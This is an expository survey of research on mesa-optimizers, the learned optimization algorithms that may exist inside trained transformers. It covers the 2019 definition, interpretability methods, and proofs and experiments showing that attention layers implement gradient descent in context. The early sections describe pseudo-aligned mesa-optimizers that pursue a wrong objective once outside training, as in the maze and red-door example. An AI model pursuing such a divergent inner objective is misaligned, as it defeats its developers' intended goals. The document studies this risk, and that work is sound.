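# Searching for learned optimization algorithms inside trained transformers

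## What a mesa-optimizer is and what finding one would require

A neural network uses a large collection of adjustable numbers, called weights, to turn an input into an output. Programmers choose a score, such as the error rate on a set of labeled photographs or the reward in a game, and run a training algorithm that gradually changes the weights to improve the score. The training algorithm is nearly always some form of gradient descent, an optimization algorithm that repeatedly shifts the weights in the direction that most reduces the error. Nothing in the training setup rules out weights that carry out an optimization algorithm of their own, although people usually think of the trained network as a fixed formula from inputs to outputs.

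*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defined this possibility and called such a network a mesa-optimizer, using "mesa" (below) as the opposite of "meta" (above). The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so anyone who wants to find a mesa-optimizer in a real network must first work out what would count as one.

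### The 2019 definition

On this definition, a system is an optimizer if it internally searches a space of options for those that score high on an objective function "explicitly represented within the system". The options can be outputs, plans, policies, strategies or anything similar, and an objective function is a rule that gives each option a score. Gradient descent qualifies because it searches possible weights for ones that do better on the training objective. So does a planning program that searches possible plans and picks one that scores well.

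Hubinger and colleagues use an example from Daniel Filan to show that an object can be optimized for a task without being an optimizer. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle far more reliably than a random piece of plastic would, but it runs no algorithm and compares no alternatives. The optimizer is the person who designed the cap by searching through possible tools for one that would hold water in. An ordinary image classifier is similar, because gradient descent optimized it for low error but it generally performs no optimization itself.

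When a trained network meets the definition, there are two optimizers. The training process is the base optimizer, and the score it optimizes is the base objective. The network is the mesa-optimizer, and the criterion it uses in its own search is the mesa-objective. Programmers write the base objective, but they have no comparable control over the mesa-objective, which is whatever criterion gradient descent happened to find that produced good scores during training. The term "mesa-optimizer" describes the whole network by the kind of algorithm it runs, rather than a small agent somewhere in the weights.

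The 2019 paper uses TreeQN, a game-playing system, to illustrate what such a network might compute. TreeQN estimates the value of an action by expanding a tree of predicted future states. Its designers built in this tree search, whereas a mesa-optimizer would learn a similar optimization procedure through training alone.

Most of the confusion in this subject comes from mistaking a third objective, the behavioral objective, for the mesa-objective. The behavioral objective is the one a system appears to pursue. Formally, it is what perfect inverse reinforcement learning, the technique of inferring a reward function from an agent's actions, would recover. Everything has a behavioral objective in this sense, even a brick or a bottle cap, though it may be only the trivial objective of doing exactly what the thing does. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Hubinger gave the less trivial example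 of OpenAI Five, a system that played the video game Dota 2 at a roughly professional level. It clearly behaved as though its objective were to win, but Hubinger guessed that it contained many heuristics, perhaps a little search, and no very coherent objective. Gradient descent had selected those heuristics because they won games, which is enough to explain why the behavior looks purposeful.

### Why internal structure matters

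Whether a winning player uses heuristics or search matters because of what happens on new inputs. Hubinger and colleagues give the example of an agent that is trained to navigate mazes and rewarded for reaching a door, where every door in training happens to be red. Reaching a door and reaching something red then earn the same reward. In new mazes with blue doors and red objects that are not doors, the agent may go to the blue door, fail and wander about, or travel efficiently to the red objects. In the last case, it has kept all of its skill at mazes but applied it to the wrong target.

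This last outcome is the one that worried them. They call a mesa-optimizer pseudo-aligned if its objective agrees with the base objective on the training data but not robustly elsewhere. They call the task of closing the gap between the two objectives the inner alignment problem. Their other illustration is human evolution, which they offer only as an evocative analogy. Natural selection favored organisms that were better at passing on their genes. It produced brains that search for ways to get food, comfort and company, and people with those brains may decide not to have children.

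The maze also shows why a purely behavioral definition would not have been enough. In training, the door-seeking agent and the red-seeking agent act identically, and an agent with no internal objective might act the same way. Filan, AXRP's host, objected to Hubinger that behavior would seem easier to make predictions about, since gradient descent selects mostly on behavior and hardly anyone can say what goes on inside a network. Hubinger agreed that training works mostly on behavior. But when many networks fit the training data equally well, which one training produces depends on its inductive biases, which are its built-in tendencies toward some kinds of network over others. Working out whether those biases lead to optimizers requires knowing what an optimizer is like inside, for instance how simple it is.

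Applying a definition based on internal structure requires reading that structure correctly. Filan illustrated the difficulty with a program that finds the shortest path through a maze. Its variable "my_utility" holds the length of a path, and its function "my_maximizer" finds minimums. Someone who could see only the names would conclude that the program looks for the longest path. Hubinger replied that the true objective is the negative of the one the label suggests, and that tools which reveal labels without revealing the implementation can badly mislead. The same problem faces anyone who finds a signal in a network that correlates with "goal" or "value", because whether that signal is an objective depends on how the rest of the computation uses it.

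*Risks from Learned Optimization* (2019) acknowledges two further difficulties. There is "no general and precise definition" of an optimizer, and people could see little of what happens inside neural networks, which together would make it hard to evaluate whether a given model is one. The paper's wording does not specify how many options a system must consider, or how explicit "explicitly represented" has to be, and researchers have argued over such matters since. Even humans are an awkward case. Filan pointed out that people spend much of the day on habit, instinct and instructions from others. Hubinger still counted them as mesa-optimizers, though not central examples, because they search and plan at least some of the time and may use the results to revise their habits. A network could presumably mix search and heuristics in the same way.

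Hubinger and colleagues raise the other difficulty in the paper's seventh footnote. The real worry, they say, is optimization toward a coherent but unsafe objective. They assume that search provides enough structure to expect a coherent objective, and they call this assumption reasonable, but they add that it is unclear whether search is necessary or sufficient. If it is not sufficient, a researcher who finds a search procedure in a network has not yet shown that the network steers consistently toward a goal. If it is not necessary, a network could fail every test for search and still have the property that made mesa-optimizers seem dangerous.

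### When training should produce search

The paper tries to predict where mesa-optimizers will appear. Tic-tac-toe should not produce one, since a few simple rules are enough to play it perfectly. Chess and Go are better candidates because they have too many positions for a list of prepared responses to cover. A search procedure can work out a move for the current position, even if that position never occurred in training. The strongest chess and Go programs of 2019 relied on hand-coded tree search.

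A bias toward simple solutions should also favor mesa-optimization. A network that must get through one very long maze could store every turn, but a general method for finding a path through any maze is much shorter to describe. A training process biased toward simple solutions might therefore arrive at the general method even though the training data contained a single maze. Large model capacity should also make mesa-optimization more likely, because the network can represent a wider range of algorithms. So should memory that carries over from one step to the next, because the network can store intermediate results and continue a long computation. A penalty on running time should make mesa-optimization less likely, because it favors answers worked out in advance during training over answers computed on the spot.

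The argument about diverse tasks comes with a little mathematics. Measure optimization in bits, where each bit cuts the remaining space of options in half. An environment contains N different situations, and each requires a completely distinct policy. The base optimizer can apply P bits in total, an amount roughly proportional to the number of training steps. To produce a network capable of x bits of search while it runs, the base optimizer must spend f(x) of those bits. The rest, P − f(x), goes into tuning prepared responses, and because the situations have nothing in common, each receives only one Nth of it. Search at run time does not have to be shared out in this way. All x bits go to whichever situation the network is facing. The best amount of internal search is therefore

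x* = argmax [ (P − f(x)) / N + x ], subject to f(x) ≤ P,

where "argmax" means the value of x that makes the expression in brackets as large as possible.

Hubinger and colleagues leave P and f general. As an arbitrary example, take P = 100 bits and suppose that search ability x requires f(x) = x² bits. Setting the derivative of the expression, 1 − 2x/N, to zero gives x = N/2. This holds until x reaches 10, when search uses all 100 bits.

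| Situations (N) | Best x | Tuning per situation, in bits | Total per situation, in bits | Total with no internal search, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 49.5 | 50.5 | 50 |
| 10 | 5 | 7.5 | 12.5 | 10 |
| 20 | 10 | 0 | 10 | 5 |

With two situations, internal search raises the total by only one percent. With twenty, it doubles the total, and the best policy is to spend nothing on prepared responses. Beyond twenty, the best x stays at 10, while the return on pure tuning keeps shrinking toward zero.

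This result depends on the model's assumptions, many of which its authors call questionable. The most consequential is that every situation needs its own policy, which is rarely true of real tasks. A rule of thumb such as "do not leave the queen where a pawn can take it" helps in an enormous number of chess positions, so training effort spent on it improves play in all of them, which reduces the advantage of search. The model also assumes that the training effort needed to build a searcher, f(x), does not depend on the number of situations, N. It sets no limit on computation at run time, though its authors acknowledge that there must be one. They also concede that N is vague, because one can divide the same environment into situations coarsely or finely.

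The formula describes a base optimizer that picks the best x, but gradient descent moves by small local improvements. If half a search algorithm is useless, there may be no sequence of improvements that leads to a whole one. The paper discusses this problem as "reachability" and leaves open how serious it is. The conditions are best read as a guide to where one might look for mesa-optimizers. When Filan asked in 2021 how often the networks people train are mesa-optimizers, Hubinger replied "I have no idea" and guessed that most were not.

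### How researchers look inside a transformer

Most of the networks researchers have searched since are transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes how a transformer produces text. The model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and represents each token as a long list of numbers. A stack of layers then refines these lists, one layer at a time. The list at a given layer and position is called an activation. After the last layer, the model converts the result into a probability for every token that might come next.

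A forward pass is one run of the model from input to output with its weights fixed, and it yields one new token. To write a sentence, the model appends that token to the input and runs again, using only its weights and the text so far. This matters for the 2019 conditions because a forward pass has a fixed number of layers, so a search that needs more successive steps than there are layers cannot fit in one pass. Across many passes, the growing text can act as a memory, which removes much of that limit.

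Inside each layer, components called attention heads move information between positions. They are the only route by which one token can affect the computation at another, and in text-generating models the traffic runs in one direction, from earlier positions to later ones. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, use a made-up example in which a model completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". An attention head copies information about "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination by raising the probability of "Prize". (Heads can apparently do more elaborate things than copy, including something close to a step of gradient descent.)

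Researchers mainly use three methods to find out what such components contribute. The simplest is the linear probe. A researcher records activations on many inputs, labels each input with some fact, and trains a simple classifier to predict the label from the activations. In a worked example from *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a probe on the twelfth layer tells positive from negative text with 92 percent accuracy. This shows that sentiment can be decoded from that layer, but not that the model uses it, since the information may be a by-product of something else. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) recounts that early studies recovered linguistic information with surprisingly high accuracy even from randomized embeddings. Decoding a future chess move from a network is therefore a reason to investigate further,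 but it cannot show that the network is planning.

To learn whether the network uses the information, a researcher has to change the network's activations and see how the output changes. In activation patching, the researcher runs the model on one prompt, such as "The Louvre is in", and saves the activations. They then run it on a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", but overwrite one activation with its saved value. If the answer moves from Rome toward Paris, that activation carries information about the landmark which affects the output. Heimersheim and Nanda stress that the direction of the patch matters. If pasting an activation from a successful run into a failed one restores the right answer, the activation was sufficient to do so in that setting. Pasting an activation from a failed run into a successful one tests whether the original was necessary. The two tests can easily give different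 results. In the "Nobel Peace" example, restoring the neuron alone brings back "Prize", while restoring the attention head alone does nothing, because the neuron also requires the word "Peace". But replacing either component's activation with one from a failed run breaks the answer.

Ablation is cruder. The researcher removes a component by setting its activations to zero or to their average over many inputs, then checks what the network can no longer do. A large drop in performance suggests that the network relied on the component, but a small drop is harder to interpret because networks often contain redundant components. Heimersheim and Nanda describe backup heads, which do little until an ablation disables the head that normally does the job, and then recover much of the lost performance, about 70 percent in one study. *A Theory of Conditional Collapse under Low-Rank Weight-Space Ablations*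 (2026) proves that how well a component passes a patching test is generally unrelated to how much performance drops when it is removed, because of redundancy. Zeroing a component can also push activations far outside their usual range and break the network for reasons unrelated to the component's normal role.

Even a clean patching result is limited evidence for a particular mechanism. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for? (2023)* shows that replacing part of an activation can change the output in the expected way by activating a pathway that the model does not normally use. Joshi and colleagues add that several different circuits can respond identically to the same patch, so a successful experiment finds one path from the activation to the output but does not prove that this path is the only one, or "the mechanism". In *Position*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked ten well-known interpretability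 papers and found that none had a dedicated statement of the assumptions under which its causal conclusions would follow. Their sample was small and hand-picked, but their slogan, "Validation is not identification", is a fair warning to researchers testing a hypothesis as elaborate as "this network runs a search".

### Five questions for any claimed discovery

Put the definition together with the methods, and a claim to have found a mesa-optimizer has to answer the following.

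1. Does the network consider several candidates?
2. Is there a criterion inside the network that ranks them?
3. Does the selection cause the output?
4. Does the procedure work on unfamiliar cases?
5. Did the procedure arise without anyone training the network to carry it out as such?

The 2019 definition by Hubinger and colleagues requires candidates and a criterion, both of which are harder to establish than they sound. Evidence of search would include moves that the network represents and then rejects. A network that represents only the right move three turns ahead does represent the future, but it may be recalling a single continuation, which is not search. The candidates need not be present all at once. Hubinger and colleagues count hill-climbing as search, so a procedure that holds one candidate and keeps improving it qualifies if an objective guides the improvements. A probe that decodes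 "how good this option is" would be initial evidence of a criterion. An experiment in which raising the internal score of a rejected option makes the network choose it would be more convincing.

That experiment would also give strong evidence about causation. A network might compute several continuations, and even score them, while its answer comes from a quick heuristic elsewhere in the network. Within the limits described above, patching and ablation can show whether the answer depends on those continuations and scores, but probing cannot.

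Unfamiliar cases matter because they were the original reason for caring about search, and because they help distinguish a procedure from memorized answers. A network that solves only mazes like those in its training set may have memorized many maze fragments. Success on larger or differently built mazes would be stronger evidence of search, but good heuristics generalize too, so evidence from inside the network is still needed. If the network does search, its behavior in new cases also helps show what it searches for, as with the red objects and the blue doors.

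How a network was trained matters because it helps distinguish mesa-optimization from related cases. Programmers built tree search into TreeQN, so finding tree search there would be unsurprising. Meta-learning is a closer case. In the work that the 2019 paper describes as closest to producing mesa-optimizers, researchers trained networks on many different reinforcement-learning problems, so that a network had to learn how to solve each new one as it encountered it. No one wrote the inner learning procedure, but the training tasks practically required one. It would be more interesting to find an optimization algorithm in a network trained for some other purpose, such as predicting the next word or winning a game, where the algorithm emerged because it helped with that task.

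## How an attention layer can perform a step of gradient descent

Language models often do better at a task when the prompt includes a few worked examples, even though their weights stay fixed. Researchers call this in-context learning. It is a natural place to look for a learned optimizer, because the forward pass must somehow use the examples to improve the answer. In *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent*, von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues (2023) proposed that it does this by gradient descent. The examples would serve as a small training set, and the network's layers would take steps that reduce the error on it within one forward pass. The researchers described transformers that work this way as mesa-optimizers.

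One can show algebraically that, with the right weights, a single simplified attention layer outputs exactly the number that one step of gradient descent would give.

### One step by hand

Suppose a prompt contains the pairs (1, 2) and (2, 4), followed by the query 3. The model to fit is y = Wx, where W is a single number. Both pairs fit W = 2, so the right answer to the query is 6. Start from W = 0, which predicts zero for everything, and measure the squared error:

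L(W) = ½ Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)²

The gradient of this loss is Σ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢ. At W = 0 it equals (0 − 2)·1 + (0 − 4)·2 = −10. Gradient descent moves W against the gradient, so a step size of 0.1 gives W = 0 + 0.1·10 = 1. The prediction for the query is now 3, halfway to the right answer. (Von Oswald and colleagues average the loss over the examples where this version adds it up, so in their notation the step size would be 0.2.)

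The same prediction can be written without mentioning W. After one step from zero, W is 0.1 · Σ yᵢxᵢ, so the prediction for a query x_q is

0.1 · Σ yᵢ(xᵢx_q).

Each example contributes its y, weighted by the product of its input and the query. Here that gives 0.1·(2·3 + 4·6) = 3. Attention heads compute sums of this form.

### The same step as attention

An attention head multiplies each token's list of numbers by three matrices, which produce a query, a key and a value for that token. To update a token, the head scores every token it can draw on by multiplying the updated token's query and the other token's key entry by entry and adding up the results. The head then adds up the values, weighted by their scores, passes the sum through a projection matrix, and adds the result to the token. In a standard transformer, softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. Von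 Oswald and colleagues use linear attention, which leaves softmax out.

Put each pair into one token, (x, y), and write the query as (3, 0), with the zero holding the place of the unknown answer. The construction then sets the matrices as follows:

- The key and query matrices keep x and discard y, so the score between an example and the query is xᵢx_q.
- The value matrix returns the error of the starting model, W₀xᵢ − yᵢ, where W₀ is the starting value of W. With W₀ = 0, this is just −yᵢ.
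- The projection matrix multiplies everything by the step size, 0.1.

The first example has a score of 3 and a value of −2. The second has a score of 6 and a value of −4. The layer therefore adds 0.1·(−6 − 24) = −3 to the placeholder. A final output matrix flips the sign, which gives a prediction of 3, as before.

The minus signs allow the layers to stack. The layer also updates the example tokens by the same rule, changing the first target from 2 to 1 and the second from 4 to 2. These are the errors that remain after the first step, since W = 1 predicts 1 and 2 for the two inputs. Subtracting the new W's predictions from the targets has the same effect on the loss as changing W and leaving the data alone, as ordinary gradient descent does. W therefore stays at zero in the attention layer's version, and the network never represents it as a number.

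A second layer with the same matrices repeats the calculation on the reduced targets. It adds 0.1·(−1·3 − 2·6) = −1.5 to the placeholder, which becomes −4.5, so the prediction becomes 4.5. Calculated by hand, the gradient at W = 1 is −5, so the second step gives W = 1.5 and the same prediction. In this example, each further layer halves the remaining error. The sum over examples must exclude the query token, because its placeholder is no longer zero from the second layer on and would add an unwanted term.

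The same method works in principle when x is a list of numbers and W is a matrix. Two other simplifications matter more. The first is that each token contains both x and y. Prompts normally put them in separate tokens, but von Oswald and colleagues show that an earlier attention layer can copy each y into the token that holds its x. The second is that the model is linear, so it cannot fit a curve. If the network first passes each input through a multilayer perceptron (the other main component of a transformer layer, which transforms each token separately), the attention layer can fit a linear model to the transformed inputs, which amounts to fitting a curve to the original inputs.

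A single step from zero can also be described as kernel smoothing, an old statistical method that predicts from known answers, weighting each by how similar its input is to the query. Von Oswald and colleagues acknowledge that the two are equivalent for one layer but argue that they differ in deeper models, where later layers work on the errors left by earlier ones. Under the 2019 definition, a single layer that applies one fixed formula hardly counts as search, but a deep stack that keeps improving one implicit W resembles hill-climbing, which does count.

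### Preconditioning

The example needed many steps only because 0.1 was a poor choice of step size. Dividing the first gradient by the sum of the squared inputs, 1² + 2² = 5, takes W from 0 to 10/5 = 2 in one step, and the prediction is then exactly 6.

A better step size is enough when the inputs have one dimension, but when they have several, there may be no single step size that works. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023) show in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context* that one plain gradient step from zero gives an estimate of W distorted by the spread of the inputs. Suppose the inputs have two coordinates, with variances of 1 and 4, and the true W is (1, 1). With many examples and a step size of 1 on the averaged loss, one step gives about (1, 4). A step size of 0.25 gives about (0.25, 1), which corrects the second coordinate but makes the first too small. The remedy is to multiply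 the gradient by a matrix called a preconditioner, which here leaves the first coordinate unchanged and divides the second by 4. In general, the ideal preconditioner is the inverse of the covariance matrix, which describes how widely the inputs spread in each direction.

An attention layer can include a preconditioner without extra parameters, because the matrix can be absorbed into the product of the key and query matrices. But the preconditioner is then fixed in the weights and cannot change from prompt to prompt. Gatmiry, Saunshi and colleagues (2024), in *Can Looped Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-Step Gradient Descent for In-Context Learning?*, point out that the exact one-step answer requires the covariance of the particular examples in the prompt. Training can therefore at best find a preconditioner that suits the typical prompt. Suppose a network whose weights contain the factor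 1/5, which gave the exact answer above, receives the pair (2, 4) twice. The squared inputs now sum to 8 instead of 5, so the step overshoots to W = 16/5 = 3.2 and the prediction is 9.6 instead of 6.

### Which weights are best

The argument so far shows only that suitable weights exist. This is a weak claim, since transformers can implement a very wide range of algorithms. A stronger claim is that these weights give the lowest possible training loss, and a third is that training finds them. Each claim needs its own proof, though people often conflate the three when they say that transformers do gradient descent.

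*One Step of Gradient Descent is Provably the Optimal In-Context Learner* (Mahankali, Hashimoto and Ma, 2023) proves the second claim for a network with a single linear attention layer and one head. Each training prompt has its own hidden W. Both W and the inputs are drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the targets include random noise. The weights with the lowest possible expected squared error make this network perform one step of gradient descent from W = 0, with a particular step size.

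The best predictor for this task is ridge regression, a version of linear regression that penalizes large weights. It requires inverting a matrix built from the inputs in the prompt, which one linear attention layer cannot do. Mahankali and colleagues show that the training loss equals a constant plus the average squared distance between the W that the layer implicitly uses and the ridge solution. Since neither the inputs nor the hidden W favor any direction, by symmetry the closest the layer can get to that solution is a multiple of Σ yᵢxᵢ, which is the gradient step.

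Their result for nonlinear targets supports this reading. When a random neural network of any depth generates the targets, the best single layer still takes one gradient step on a *linear* regression problem. They attribute this to the limits of the architecture. In the 2019 terminology, the inner objective here reflects what the layer can compute more than it reflects the task.

Ahn, Cheng and colleagues (2023), in *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning*, considered inputs that spread unevenly. The optimal single layer then takes one preconditioned step. If λᵢ is the variance of the inputs along one of their main directions and n is the number of examples, the preconditioner multiplies the gradient in that direction by

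1 / [ (1 + 1/n)λᵢ + (1/n)Σλₖ ].

This factor approaches 1/λᵢ, the ideal correction, as the number of examples grows. When there are few examples, the additional terms shrink the step, which guards against relying too heavily on a small sample. If all d directions have a variance of 1, the factor is n/(n + d + 1). In ten dimensions, ten examples give 10/21, slightly less than half a full step, and a thousand examples give 0.99.

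The results are weaker for deeper networks. Ahn and colleagues prove that L linear layers can perform L preconditioned steps, each with its own preconditioner, but this again shows only that suitable weights exist. For two layers, they prove optimality only when the data are evenly spread, the preconditioners are symmetric, and the weights are restricted so that each layer can change the targets but not the inputs. The best such network takes two gradient steps with a separate step size for each coordinate.

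For more than two layers, they identify critical points, where the loss is essentially flat. A critical point may be the best solution, only a local minimum, or a saddle. The ones they found correspond to sensible algorithms. When the layers can also change the inputs, one of them matches GD++, a variant that von Oswald and colleagues had identified in trained networks. GD++ takes gradient steps and also shrinks the inputs most in the directions where they spread most. If the squared inputs sum to 4 in one direction and 1 in another, a shrinkage setting of 0.1 multiplies the inputs by 0.6 and 0.9. The sums become 1.44 and 0.81, which makes the problem more even for the next gradient step.

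### Whether training finds them

Identifying the weights that minimize the loss does not guarantee that gradient descent will reach them. The loss of even a single linear attention layer is non-convex, meaning that it need not slope steadily down to one lowest point. *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention* (2026) notes in its review of the field that Ahn and colleagues characterized the optimal weights but did not prove that training converges to them.

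Zhang and colleagues gave that proof for one linear layer. They studied gradient flow, an idealized form of gradient descent with infinitely small steps, on the average loss over infinitely many prompts. They proved that gradient flow reaches the optimum Ahn and colleagues had described if the starting weights are small enough and have a special structure. *Understanding the Role of Training Data in Test-Time Scaling* (2025) extends the approach to gradient descent with a constant step size, for a layer that must output an estimate of W itself.

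The formula that training reaches also shows how the network will behave on unfamiliar prompts. It handles new values of W well, and with enough examples it handles noisy targets and unusual queries. It does badly when the example inputs have a different spread from those in training. If every input in the prompt, including the query, is twice as large as usual, the formula gives a prediction about four times too large, whereas least squares would not make this error. Zhang and colleagues found that even a layer trained on prompts with many different spreads remained brittle, although larger, nonlinear transformers did better in their experiments.

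A longer prompt cannot fully correct a network that trained on short ones, because the shrinkage that suited ten examples stays in the weights. In the evenly spread, ten-dimensional case, a layer trained on ten examples per prompt would predict only 10/21 of the right answer, even with unlimited examples in the prompt. The layer has learned a step tuned to a particular distribution of problems rather than a general method for regression.

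Repeating the step helps, as Gatmiry and colleagues showed for looped transformers, which run the same linear layer several times. They proved that the best weights perform multi-step preconditioned gradient descent, with a preconditioner close to the inverse of the typical covariance. They also proved that gradient flow gets close to this optimum when the inputs are spread evenly and training adjusts only the preconditioner. With two loops and five input dimensions, the optimality theorem requires about 41 million examples per prompt. This requirement seems to be a limit of the proof, because in their simulations the learned preconditioner was close to the predicted one even with fewer examples than dimensions.

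Looping also reduces the sensitivity to spread. When the earlier network with the factor 1/5 receives a prompt that contains (2, 4) twice, successive steps give W = 3.2, 1.28, 2.43 and 1.74, which overshoot 2 by less each time and converge to it. The steps would diverge if the squared inputs summed to more than 10, twice the amount for which the factor is ideal. Likewise, the general theorem states that the error shrinks with each loop as long as the spread in every direction stays above zero and below about twice its training value.

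All of these networks train on prompts made of separate examples, and only the answer to the query counts toward the loss. Language models instead train autoregressively, predicting every next element of a sequence. Zheng, Huang and colleagues (2024) analyzed a simple version of this in *On Mesa-Optimization in Autoregressively Trained Transformers*. Each sequence follows the rule xₜ₊₁ = Wxₜ, with a new hidden W that rotates each coordinate without changing its size. The network is one linear attention layer, and each token contains an element and its predecessor. They proved that gradient flow from diagonal starting weights converges to weights that implement one step of gradient descent on the least-squares problem of predicting each element from the one before. The result requires the first element to meet a condition on its statistical moments, which independent coordinates with a mean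 of zero satisfy.

The resulting optimizer can still perform poorly. When the first element of each sequence comes from a normal distribution, the prediction is on average only one fifth of the true value, however long the context. The step size settles at the ratio of the fourth to the sixth moment of a starting coordinate, which for a variance of σ² is 3σ⁴/15σ⁶ = 1/(5σ²). The attention sum contributes a factor of σ² on average, and multiplying this by the step size gives 1/5. Each sequence keeps its own scale, so no single step size suits them all. The method succeeds if every sequence starts from a vector with one nonzero entry of a fixed size.

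The condition on the data also matters. If every sequence starts from a vector of ones, Zheng and colleagues prove that training does not lead to plain gradient descent on the least-squares problem. They conjecture that it leads to a preconditioned version, and their simulations support this.

For linear attention, then, the proofs cover the following ground.

| Source | Network | What is proved | Main restrictions |
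|---|---|---|---|
| Von Oswald and colleagues | One or more layers | Suitable weights exist | Each token holds a complete example |
| Mahankali and colleagues | One layer | One step is optimal | Normally distributed inputs |
| Ahn and colleagues | One layer | One preconditioned step is optimal | Normally distributed inputs, no noise |
| Ahn and colleagues | Two layers | Two steps are optimal | Restricted weights, even spread |
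| Ahn and colleagues | Deeper networks | Gradient-based algorithms are critical points | Restricted weights |
| Zhang and colleagues | One layer | Training reaches the optimum | Special starting weights, gradient flow |
| Zheng and colleagues | One layer, autoregressive | Training reaches one step | Special starting weights, condition on first element |
| Gatmiry and colleagues | One layer, looped | Several steps are optimal, and training gets close to them | Very long prompts, restricted weights; even spread for the training result |

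### Putting softmax back

Real language models mostly use softmax, which turns the example's scores of 3 and 6 into weights of about 0.05 and 0.95. The head then returns a weighted average of the two answers, about 3.9. An average of 2 and 4 can never reach 6, and a fixed projection matrix can rescale it only by the same factor for every prompt. Von Oswald and colleagues found that a single softmax head could not match a gradient step. Two heads can approximate one, because for small scores softmax is roughly a constant plus the linear score, and subtracting one head from the other cancels the constant.

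*Softmax as Linear Attention in the Large-Prompt Regime* (2025) shows that softmax attention behaves more like linear attention as the prompt grows, and uses this to relate its training to the convergence result of Zhang and colleagues. *Self-Attention as a Covariance Readout* (2026) constructs a softmax head that approximates one gradient step in long contexts. A stack of K layers approximates K steps, assuming the approximation holds well enough at every layer. In simulations with a few hundred examples, the match to gradient descent was almost exact.

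But a long prompt cannot make up for too few layers. *Multi-layer Cross-attention is Provably Optimal for Multi-modal In-context Learning* (2026) considers a task that combines different kinds of data and proves that one attention layer, linear or softmax and with any number of heads, cannot match the best predictor even when the context is infinitely long. The best predictor divides by a quantity that varies from prompt to prompt, and a fixed matrix cannot do that, which is the same problem as with the factor 1/5 above.

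Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025), in *Softmax > Linear*, analyze softmax attention directly on classification, which is closer to choosing the next token than regression is. They show that, for input vectors of length one, a softmax layer can perform one step of *kernel* gradient descent. The model it fits compares inputs by a similarity measure that falls off smoothly with distance, so it can draw curved boundaries between classes. The normalization in softmax acts as a learning rate that adapts to the context and becomes smaller when many examples lie near the query. This stretches the idea of gradient descent somewhat, because each query gets its own step size, whereas ordinary gradient descent fits one model and applies it to any query. The proof shows only that such weights exist, and the evidence that training finds them is experimental.

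Other work suggests that plain gradient descent is one of a larger family of algorithms. *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent* (2026) studies sequences in which the next symbol's probabilities are a weighted average of predictions from several earlier symbols, and the network has to infer the weights. It links a simplified transformer to one step of mirror descent, a relative of gradient descent suited to weights that must stay positive and sum to one.

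*Transformers Efficiently Perform In-Context Logistic Regression via Normalized Gradient Descent* (2026) proves a convergence result for a single-layer transformer whose training targets come from a teacher that runs ordinary gradient descent. The layer cannot copy this teacher perfectly, and training instead converges to one step of normalized gradient descent, a variant that rescales the gradient.

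## Small transformers trained on synthetic data

The proofs about attention layers concern very simple networks and idealized training. To find out what ordinary training produces, researchers invent small prediction problems, train transformers on them from scratch, and compare the results with textbook algorithms. Because they generate the data themselves, they can calculate the best possible prediction for every problem, which nobody can do for ordinary text.

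### Training directly on regression

Many of these experiments follow the setup of *What Can Transformers Learn In-Context?* (2022). For each prompt, a program draws a hidden list of 20 weights, w, from a normal distribution. It then draws inputs x and computes each target y as the dot product of w and x. The transformer receives a series of these pairs and predicts the target for a new input. The targets contain no noise, so the best method is ordinary least squares, which chooses the w that minimizes the total squared error on the examples.

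Akyürek, Schuurmans and colleagues (2022), in *What learning algorithm is in-context learning?*, trained transformers with up to 16 layers on eight-dimensional linear regression and tested which textbook method the networks most resembled. They compared predictions and also estimated the weight vector w that each network implicitly used, by giving it many queries after the same examples and fitting a linear model to its answers. Their best network agreed closely with least squares, with a squared difference below 0.01, and much less well with a single gradient step or with averaging the nearest examples. When a prompt had fewer than eight examples, many choices of w fit perfectly, and the network's predictions matched those of the w with the smallest norm, the usual convention for least squares. When the targets contained noise, the predictions matched ridge regression with the optimal penalty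 for that amount of noise.

The best-fitting method depended on the network's depth. One-layer networks were closest to a single step of gradient descent, though the match was still poor. Networks with two to four layers were closest to ridge regression, and those with eight or more to least squares. Akyürek and colleagues also trained probes on the activations of a network that solved four-dimensional problems. They could decode the sum Σ yᵢxᵢ, which appears in the gradient step, from about the seventh layer, and the least-squares w from about the twelfth. A regression algorithm would compute them in the same order. But nonlinear probes worked better than linear ones, so the network did not store these quantities in the simple form that the theoretical constructions use. Probing alone also cannot show that the network used them.

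Von Oswald and colleagues found a closer match in a simpler network. They trained one linear attention layer on ten-dimensional problems, with each input and its target in a single token. They then compared it with a layer they had constructed by hand to perform a gradient step. The predictions and the implicit models were almost identical. Since different algorithms can give the same predictions, they also compared the weights. After a simple correction for scale, they averaged the trained weights with the constructed ones, and the resulting layer performed as well as either one. Both layers got worse in the same way on inputs larger than those in training. When they applied the trained layer repeatedly, with a slightly reduced step size, its error fell exactly as it does for repeated gradient steps.

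Deeper networks matched gradient descent less closely. Networks with two or five linear layers beat plain gradient descent with the same number of steps. They matched GD++, a variant that also transforms the inputs, after the researchers tuned a step size and a shrinkage setting for each layer. For the five-layer network, tuning only ten numbers made the predictions align almost perfectly. But averaging that network's weights with the constructed ones now increased the error, so the evidence that it runs GD++ is mostly behavioral. Networks with softmax aligned less well than the linear ones. When inputs and targets came in separate tokens, a two-layer network matched one gradient step instead of two, apparently because it used its first layer to copy each target next to its input.

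Every training prompt was a new regression problem, and the loss was the error on that problem. The task therefore practically required some regression procedure, as in the meta-learning systems that Hubinger and colleagues discussed in 2019. These experiments show which procedure transformers learn in this setting, but they provide little evidence about whether optimization arises when the task doesn't require it.

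### Training only to predict the next element

Von Oswald, Schlegel and colleagues acknowledged this weakness in *Uncovering mesa-optimization algorithms in Transformers* (2023, revised 2024), writing that such a setup leaves in-context learning "'forced' by the training regime". They trained transformers only to predict each next element of a sequence, as language models do.

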